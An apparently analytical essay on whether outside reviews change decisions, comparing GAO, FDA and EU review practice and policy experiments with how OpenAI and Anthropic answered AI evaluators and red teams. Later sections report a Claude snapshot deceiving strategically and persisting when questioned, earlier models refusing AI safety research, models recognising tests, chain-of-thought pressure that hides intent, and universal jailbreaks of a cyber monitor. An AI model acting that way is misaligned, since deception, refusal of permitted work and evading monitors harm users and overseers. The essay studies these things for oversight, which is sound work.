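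An implementation rate gives every recommendation equal weight. For example, an outside evaluator might give an AI developer nine recommendations for clearer documents and better records, and a tenth to delay a launch until a safeguard works. A developer that carries out the first nine and launches on schedule can report a rate of 90%, while one that accepts only the delay would score 10%. Evaluators who expect to be judged by this rate also have a reason to recommend things the developer is likely to do. GAO treats the share of its recommendations that agencies implement as a measure of its own performance.

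The scoring method can also raise a rate. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) covers 2,148 proposals since 2011 for reducing duplication and saving money. Congress and agencies had fully addressed 72% of them by March 2026, or 77% if partly addressed proposals are included. The match with the government-wide rate is a coincidence. Partial progress is worth recording, but a half-implemented safeguard can provide much less than half the protection, for instance if it blocks one route to a dangerous answer and leaves another open.

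Cumulative totals in particular look better when there has been more time to act. GAO reports that, as of August 2025, agencies had implemented about 84% of more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. Agencies had had 15 years to act on some of these and only months to act on others. The total does not show how long systems stayed exposed before agencies acted, which may be the most important fact about a security weakness.

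The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, reported an even higher rate. According to Sandison, its study of two years of evaluations found that the agency had implemented or was implementing 88% of recommendations. About two-thirds had led to better performance. The reviewer advised caution, because managers had almost always judged performance "intuitively". The 88% could also include unfinished work, and the people responsible for the work could be the ones judging whether it had helped.

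GAO's procedure is more demanding, at least when GAO claims credit for a benefit. Its staff must document that the agency has substantially completed the action and that GAO's work helped cause the result. In GAO's example, staff obtain documents showing that an agency has changed a business practice. This comes closer to the strict test than most tracking systems do, though GAO still judges its own influence.

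An agency's implementation rate also depends on how its tracking system treats abandoned recommendations. If an agency carries out 70 of 100 recommendations and closes another ten as out of date, its rate is 70%. If it removes those ten from the count, the rate rises to 78% without any further work. Closing them can be reasonable. As Sandison points out, treating implementation as success assumes that each recommendation was the best solution, and sometimes it was not.

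A public list avoids much of this trouble. The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act requires each federal agency to publish an annual list of the public recommendations from GAO and inspectors general that have stayed open for at least a year. HHS's *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 such recommendations for the US health department. It also identifies 26 that the department closed during the year without implementing them, because it disagreed or because they were no longer valid. Outsiders can look up a particular recommendation in the list, which they can't do with a percentage. Researchers have since tried to count how AI developers respond to recommendations, with much less information.

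### Drugs that companies sell before the final trial

The US system of accelerated drug approval, which began in 1992, is the closest long-running comparison for a conditional reassessment commitment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may let a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that the drug is reasonably likely to benefit patients. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

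The drug's maker and the FDA set a date for completing each confirmatory trial. The health department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 approved applications still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

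About 13% of all the approvals had an overdue trial, compared with 34% of those with trials still to finish. The second figure better describes the outstanding promises. Neither counts trials that had finished late, so both understate how often companies missed their dates. But a late trial does not show that a company was stalling, because patients may be hard to recruit for a trial of a drug that they can already get from a doctor.

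The inspector general found that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. A company gains little from quickly proving that its drug works, and it keeps earning money from a drug that doesn't work until somebody finds out. An AI developer that has promised to review a released model has a similar incentive to delay, though it can't always predict what the review will find.

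The FDA can withdraw approval when a company fails to do the trial diligently or the trial shows no benefit, but it has sometimes been slow to do so. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, researchers reported that the drug did not work in a confirmatory trial. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the approval ended only in April 2023.

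The drug Makena stayed on the market for years after the bad result, even though the condition was clear, outsiders could see that it had occurred, and a regulator had the authority to reverse the decision.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the FDA may require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, when the company still has a strong reason to start it. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

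### Laws that come with a review date

European Union laws often contain review clauses, which require the European Commission to examine how a law is working and report by a certain date. The Commission usually has to send its report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. These two bodies pass most EU laws, so they can change the law in response.

In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, judged the EU's system for reviewing its laws after adoption to be well established but incomplete. One weakness was that review clauses did not always make clear what kind of review legislators wanted, so the Court recommended common guidance on drafting them. Under a vague clause, a short progress report can satisfy a promise that some legislators may have understood as a full evaluation.

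The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, sets deadlines for its own review, so outsiders can check whether the reports are on time. It required the European Commission to report by 25 May 2020 and every four years after that. The Commission published its first report on 24 June 2020, one month late, and its second on 25 July 2024, two months late. Outsiders could not make the same check on a promise to review a model "after a significant increase in capability", because it sets no date.

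Even a report delivered on time may not change anything, because the clause requires the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary". If the Commission misses a deadline, Parliament or the Council can take it to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, but the law stays in force in the meantime. A legislature that wants more pressure can instead write an expiry date into the law, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

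## Experiments on whether evidence changes decisions

Experiments can show how officials would have acted without a finding, which a record like GAO's usually can't. If researchers give a finding to randomly chosen officials and withhold it from others, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the finding or from how they delivered it. Economists have run several such experiments, though most measured officials' beliefs or hypothetical choices rather than what governments went on to do.

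### Telling mayors what works

The best evidence on real policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of mayors from 1,818 Brazilian municipalities who attended a conference in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The letters are cheap, and mayors had said they wanted more revenue. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

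Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors were in which group phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. About 32% of the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, so roughly one in ten attending mayors adopted a policy their municipality would not otherwise have had. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and it applies only to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points on average.

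Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the research findings may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have acted because they learned that such letters exist, or might have followed a recommendation from the same people without any evidence. But the session made beliefs about the letters' effect more accurate, even among tax officials back home, which suggests that the findings had some influence.

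### Good news and bad news

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials to predict how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills, then showed most of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials revised their predictions part of the way towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. Disappointing results changed predictions about as much as encouraging ones.

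*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reached a different conclusion. The participants were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, then revised them after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size and precision of those results. Participants revised their probabilities more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse, and they gave too little weight to its precision.

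Vivalt and Coville compared the participants with an ideal reasoner who weighs old beliefs and new evidence by their precision. The two biases could lead participants to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner who started from the same beliefs would. Participants were also overconfident: their range of likely effects was 31% narrower than it should have been.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. The Brazilian officials moved about 31% of the way towards a disappointing result and 33% towards an encouraging one, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from minus 11 to plus 15 percentage points, so a moderate bias towards good news would fit both experiments. They also broadly agree that people give too little weight to precision. One of the studies shown to the Brazilian officials was about 11 times as large as another from a country at a similar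 income level. By Hjort and colleagues' calculation, the larger study should have carried about 11 times as much weight relative to officials' prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

If an AI developer's staff had the same biases, a reassuring safety test would change their minds more than an alarming one, and a four-day test would sway them nearly as much as a thorough one. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was judging the dangers of their own product. People with a launch at stake may resist bad news more strongly. But Briscese and List report in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used intervention adjusted their views after a large experiment showed that it did not work.

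Officials also care about who supports a programme. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes meant to raise enrolment. The policymakers would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the whole effect of most programmes. A developer's executives may similarly give less weight to an outside evaluator's report than to the opinion of an engineer they know.

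### Making a result easier to weigh

Officials can believe a result and still not know how much it should matter. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this with 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one from their department's budget. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the final outcome or only a step towards it.

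The employees' valuations rose much more slowly than impact. Toma and Bell estimated an elasticity of 0.33, which means that doubling a programme's impact would raise its stated value by only about 26%.

Two simple aids made stated values more sensitive to impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and a calculator that converted total cost into an annual cost per person raised it by 0.20. Doubling the impact would raise the stated value by about 51% with the side-by-side display and about 44% with the calculator. The calculator used only numbers that the employees already had.

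An elasticity below 1 is not necessarily a mistake, since an official might value launching a new programme for career reasons, whatever its size. But a change of layout should not alter such preferences, so the difficulty of the judgement probably caused at least part of the insensitivity. The main weakness is that nobody was spending real money. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also reports that the aids did not change the decisions people later made without them.

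An AI developer could use the same idea by putting a new model's results beside those of earlier models in every launch report. The report would also need to show the limit the developer set before testing, to guard against the gradual drift that Vaughan described.

### Cities that did not use their own results

Results can go unused even when an organisation helped to produce them and understands them. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had tested changes to their letters, emails and other messages. The cities had worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. In one trial, a city sent a simpler letter to some people with overdue traffic fines and compared their payment rate with that of people who didn't get it.

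The cities were unusually well placed to use the results. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. DellaVigna and colleagues later spent a year contacting the departments behind all 73 trials, run between 2015 and 2019. At least one new version had done better than the comparison in 57 trials, but cities had adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 (27%).

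The strength of the result made little difference to whether cities adopted a new message. They adopted it after 30% of trials with a positive, statistically significant result (one unlikely to be due to chance alone) and 25% of the others. They adopted 38% of the messages in the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% in the third with the smallest, but that gap could be due to chance. The adoption rate was 33% in departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial and 19% in those that did not, but that gap could also be due to chance.

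The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had sent a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time if they had, and 12% of the time if the message was new. The gap was 55 percentage points, but the researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict it expected 11.

Separating the trials by both result and routine, using the figures in the paper, gives a clearer picture of when evidence mattered:

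| | Adopted after a significant positive result | Adopted after any other result |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Message was new for the trial | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Cities that already had a routine for using the evidence adopted nearly every clear success and about half of the rest. Cities without one dropped almost everything, including 22 of 23 clear successes. The groups are small, but the cities with a routine responded markedly to evidence, which the overall figures don't show.

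DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to organisational inertia. A city that sends a letter every year only has to change the wording, whereas with a new letter, someone has to decide to send it again and find staff to do so. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing. The gap was at least as large for online messages, so printing costs do not explain it.

This part of the research is observational because the trials randomised which message residents received, not which departments already had a routine. Departments with a routine may have cared more about the outcome or been better organised. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city and allowed for policy area and staff seniority, which makes such explanations less likely but does not rule them out. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that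 the session was more persuasive to municipalities already sending letters than to others, although another model fitted the data about as well.

After about 22% of the trials, cities reported using similar wording elsewhere or running more trials of their own. This wider influence looked more like conceptual use. It was more closely related to the strength of the result and did not depend on an existing routine, but the evidence is exploratory because it relies on what city staff chose to mention.

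### Which remedy fits which obstacle

The Brazilian mayors lacked information, and giving it to them changed some policies. The employees in Toma and Bell's study had the information but found it hard to weigh, so presenting it more clearly helped. Neither remedy would have done much for the US cities, where staff who mentioned the trial results years later recalled them correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

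DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees about 25 trials in which a message had worked but the city had not adopted it, and surveyed 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups said that priority from decision makers would help adoption most, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. Nobody tested these opinions by randomly giving some departments more attention from their leaders and measuring whether they adopted more.

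If routine matters as much at an AI developer, the company should be more likely to act on a finding that requires a change to something it already does. Anthropic's quick repair of the monitoring bug that METR found fits this pattern, though any company might fix an easy bug quickly. A finding that requires a new safeguard would be easier to drop if no team exists to build or run it.

Inertia could also favour launching. If a city did nothing after a trial, no letter was sent, but a developer that does nothing after a test may launch on the planned date. Requiring a named person to approve the results before release would make delay the default. DellaVigna and colleagues similarly expect useful results to go unused at companies that test versions of their websites, unless the software adopts the winning version automatically.

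Evidence about companies is thin. DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no comprehensive record of how often firms adopt the results of such tests, and they thought firms' commercial interests made it less likely that researchers would get access to one. They list three narrower studies of firms:

- None of ten sites of a US car rental firm began to vary prices by the age of the car.
- Among 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan, 14% took up a more efficient production method after receiving evidence about it.
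- Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier.

These firms were deciding whether to adopt something that might make them more money. The public officials were considering modest programmes that served their own goals, such as collecting more tax. None of them had to delay a valuable product because a test suggested it might harm other people. If a developer gains from launching despite a warning, as in the earlier example where it bears only half the harm, clearer reports and better routines would not change its decision.

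The 27% adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to how often AI developers act on safety findings. Developers may act less often because a delay costs much more than a change to a letter. Or they may act more often because a possible catastrophe is more likely to get leaders' attention, which the city officials said they needed.

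## How developers responded to outside reviewers' recommendations

For a few AI models, the public can read both what an outside reviewer recommended and how the developer responded. These cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to make them public, so they may make developers look more responsive than they usually are. The developers' choices in these cases are still much more like a launch decision than the choices Brazilian mayors and American cities faced.

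### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose files anyone can download and modify. OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies, so it wanted to know before the release how dangerous someone could make the model. Its researchers trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They then tested whether these versions reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

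OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the research paper, non-public details of the training data and a one-hour session with the paper's authors.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. METR reports that a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned further tests or better elicitation (getting a model to show everything it can do), related to catastrophic risk, and could be completed within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the rules had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

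The time limit is understandable for a company planning a launch, and it probably made the advice more usable. But it also prevented METR from recommending the work most likely to delay the launch, such as a three-month study, even if the decision depended on it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. By its published tally, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17:

| | High-urgency | Less urgent | All |
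|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI followed nearly all of METR's urgent recommendations and about a quarter of the rest. METR marked four of its recommendations on elicitation as urgent but only one of those on new evaluations, which may explain why OpenAI followed a larger share of the advice on elicitation. Among the less urgent recommendations, OpenAI followed one in three on elicitation and one in five on new evaluations, but there were too few for that difference to mean much.

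METR writes that OpenAI reported incorporating nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The most likely reason for the difference is an item about the criteria for "High" capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed.

METR attributes the figure of nine to the model card, but OpenAI gives only a pooled count for all three reviewers there. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that they had labelled high-urgency. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's numbers. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five. But METR labelled six of its own as high-urgency, so the other two would have had to label another six to reach 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations that the reviewers had rated differently, but an outsider can't reproduce the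 count either way.

Much of the reviewers' advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the "High" threshold, had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, but not the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that a model's classification might depend on this test.

In response, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, reran all the models, and added more relevant material to the malicious fine-tuning. It also built a new troubleshooting test from 52 procedures that are not available online, so they could not have been in a model's training data. METR was generous in judging whether some recommendations had been implemented. For example, it had asked for plots showing how performance grows with more computation on both biology and cyber tests, and it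 counted this item as implemented after finding plots for only one test.

The fine-tuned model still scored below experts on ProtocolQA and on the new test. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The advice therefore led to new evidence but did not change the classification. It was still useful, because a stronger attack might have raised the model to "High", and OpenAI could not know without trying one.

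SecureBio also tested the model itself, with a finding more directly relevant to the release. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of freely downloadable models. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned version generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest such model available for comparison, but worse than o3. OpenAI responded with its own comparisons against two newer models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that they had roughly caught up. Including the newer models was reasonable, since anyone could already download them, but OpenAI itself made the comparison that removed the concern.

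### A threshold that only OpenAI can see

METR's remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI set out and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". Without them, whether a model passes a test in the model card can depend on which baseline is used. On one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus baseline of 80%.

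OpenAI told METR that it classifies models through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning criteria it writes down before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

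Both of OpenAI's answers may be true. The company may write down a threshold and then treat it as one input into a broader judgement, which its safety framework allows. A threshold used this way constrains OpenAI much less than the word "pre-registered" suggests. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed its thresholds between models. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed across releases. As a compromise, it suggests sharing any update with the public or outside reviewers before the evaluation that uses it.

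In the model card, OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, saying that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR credited OpenAI with explaining what ProtocolQA measured that the other tests could not.

OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting three high-urgency recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. Another was to rerun every evaluation with software that gives the model several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI expected this to add little. The third was a comparison with closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little because its closed models seldom refused the test questions. These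 reasons are specific enough for an expert to dispute. OpenAI published no such reasons in its card for the other eight recommendations it did not act on, although METR says that OpenAI explained its refusals to METR directly.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

OpenAI had excluded the release decision from METR's review. A few months earlier, Apollo Research had given Anthropic its opinion on whether to release a model. Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early checkpoint, or "snapshot", of Claude Opus 4, and printed Apollo's summary in the model's system card.

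Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes continued the deception when questioned about it. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice two days later. Apollo had tested an earlier version, so Anthropic did not override the advice by releasing the model. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the behaviour, though not all, to a flaw it had not yet mitigated in the earlier version, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives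 before a conversation starts). Anthropic also thought the tests were artificial, since most told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". It still called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, which weakens this account. It inferred from similar scenarios of its own that the released model behaved roughly like others already in use, and that may well be right. But Apollo's original tests could have checked Anthropic's explanation, because if obedience to bad instructions caused most of the deception, fixing the obedience should have removed most of it on those tests too. Anthropic's reply also covers only the released model, although Apollo had advised against using the snapshot internally as well.

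It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed anything. If Anthropic had already found the flaw, it would probably have fixed it without Apollo, and the finding would fail the strict test. Apollo may still have made the problem look more urgent. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the advice in full, since without the system card outsiders would not know enough to criticise the lack of a retest.

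### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Later in 2025, Anthropic began asking METR to review written arguments instead of models. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR checked the reasoning and sorted its objections by severity. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about some claim, and a "critical" one is likely to affect the main conclusion.

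METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the clearest case of an outsider changing what a developer believed about its own model. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its bad intentions, and staff can no longer rely on the reasoning to detect them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had included a negligible amount of this kind of reward. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

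An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues. Some of these are new, so Anthropic resolved more than the totals suggest. Although the revisions improved Anthropic's argument, Anthropic (2025) described them as "clarifying the situation as it existed rather than introducing new safeguards". That was appropriate for a report about the state of risk that summer, but it means the drop in issues is not evidence that risk fell.

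METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and it found Anthropic's suggested steps promising. The problem seems to have continued. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's account of the report Anthropic published in August 2026, has a heading about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received Anthropic's sabotage report on 11 February 2026, sent back a draft review on 25 February and got a revised report on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic did not say clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

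METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. METR also wanted Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of activity in its programming tool, Claude Code, up from 10%, and to test its own review systems by attacking them.

Anthropic soon had evidence of that last kind. METR (2026) reported on 25 March that its tester had found several new weaknesses during the monitoring pilot and that Anthropic had patched some of them. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also discussed adversarial testing of its monitoring. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the text to clarify that the testing had covered one key component, not the whole system. This sequence fits METR's advice, but METR's exercise must have begun before it published that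 advice, so Anthropic was already moving in this direction.

METR's third review dealt with the risk that a model could automate scientific research, and it was the most critical. Anthropic had rested its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees, whom it asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

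- The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe.
- Five employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with those five alone. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could not say that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

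METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with it based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Outside evidence led METR to agree that the risk was very low. This evidence included METR's own tests and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR dropped two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. It also recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1%".

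METR had suggested in March that Anthropic develop more rigorous tests to replace the survey. According to one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, and its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative. Harder tests are difficult to build, so the saturation is not necessarily due to neglect.

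Each of the three reviews came too late to affect the launch of the model it discussed. Opus 4 had been on sale for three months when METR started work. By the time METR (2026) published the third review, on 8 May, Anthropic had already reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that the review did not cover. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of the evidence for the evaluation therefore came from the release itself and was not available when Anthropic decided to launch the model.

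### Advice on tests and advice on release

In these cases, developers accepted a good deal of advice on how to test and how to argue, but none cancelled a launch because a reviewer advised it. Reviewers rarely had the chance to advise against a launch, which weakens this contrast as evidence of how developers treat such advice. OpenAI excluded advice of this kind, and Anthropic asked METR about models that were already public. Apollo did advise against a launch once, but its advice concerned a version that Anthropic then replaced.

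METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic each time that the risk was low or very low, and it never rated an issue as critical. So nobody knows how Anthropic would have responded if METR had rejected a main conclusion.

Advice about safeguards falls in between, and there is little evidence on it. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one suggestion, which METR considered low-priority. Anthropic patched some weaknesses in its monitoring. Extending its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100% would take much more work than those patches, and Anthropic's response to requests of that size would be better evidence of whether it acts on reviewers' advice.

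There are good reasons to expect developers to follow advice on tests more readily than advice on release. In the earlier worked example, a developer that bore half the potential harm paid for a repair but would not give up the launch, and rerunning a test usually costs less than either. It also matters who receives the advice. An OpenAI researcher can add data to an experiment without asking anyone who has promised customers a release date, whereas a delay involves all the competing interests that Weiss described. OpenAI's 14-day rule removed most of that conflict in advance, which may be why the company could accept so much of the urgent advice.

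Because of that rule, an adoption rate such as eight of 17 measures how OpenAI treated requests it had already called feasible. It is weak evidence of how much a developer would do to follow reviewers' recommendations.

### What confidentiality agreements keep from view

METR did all of this work under nondisclosure agreements, and the developers reviewed its accounts before publication. OpenAI asked for one material change to the gpt-oss post. METR had compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version while discussing how OpenAI responded on the criteria for "High" capability. METR removed the comparison because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But the comparison concerned the one urgent item on which the two sides disagreed, and an outsider would need it to judge whether the advice had made a difference.

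OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR relied partly on statements from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. The conclusions of a review like this depend partly on whether the developer told the truth, which readers have to judge for themselves.

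Anthropic had more formal power and seems to have used little of it. It could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. METR reworded one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it reports no redactions in the review of automated research. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so people could have noticed if one was never published. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. Even an unused veto can influence a review, since reviewers who want to publish may choose milder words from the start, though METR's verdict on the staff survey was not mild.

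*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access to non-public information usually rests on individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Wider access does not by itself remove that influence. METR studied companies' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but those companies also approved what it could disclose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

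Even a cooperative developer can settle a reviewer's objection privately, so that the public never sees the answer. Anthropic had written that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially when UK AISI tested them, and that Opus 4.6 was much better in this respect. METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed the cause of the improvement. Anthropic then explained the cause to METR privately, and METR withdrew the objection. The public can tell that a government tester encountered these refusals and that a later model had less of the problem, but not whether Anthropic changed the model because of the tester's findings.

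A developer's private answers can also raise new concerns. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

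METR's best remedy so far is to publish two reviews, one of the report it first received from Anthropic and one of the revised version, with a list of the issues METR dropped between the two reviews. Readers can then see what Anthropic changed after METR objected. METR recommends reading the first review.

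## What red-team reports say was fixed, deferred or accepted

OpenAI ran red-team campaigns in 2026, in which testers tried to make a model or its safeguards fail. It described both the testers' findings and its own response in its system cards. Readers have no pair of reviews like METR's for these campaigns.

A developer can respond to a finding by fixing the problem before release, releasing the model and promising to fix it later, accepting the problem as a residual risk (one that remains after all the safeguards), or publishing the finding without comment. A fix before release is the most likely of these to pass the strict test, but it doesn't pass if the developer would have made it anyway. A fix is more convincing if someone repeats the attack afterwards, which Anthropic did not do with Claude Opus 4.

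A developer that defers a fix accepts the risk until the fix is made. That can be the right decision, since no safeguard stops everything. It is harder to interpret a report that doesn't say what happened to a weakness, because the developer may have fixed it quietly or forgotten about it.

### Red-team results for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution because tests could not rule that level out. OpenAI therefore added safeguards, including the Safety Reasoner, a second AI model that reads cyber-related requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking this monitor in two campaigns.

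In one campaign, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are bypasses that work on many different prohibited requests. OpenAI gave them six test requests. Of their 21 submissions, six worked on all six requests and another 14 worked on at least four.

In the other, the red teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor failed to block, and filed 279 reports. Expert labellers confirmed 132 of these (47%) as real misses. The red teamers reported only what they thought were misses, so 47% is not the monitor's error rate. On a separate set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of the dangerous requests and 89% of the dangerous answers.

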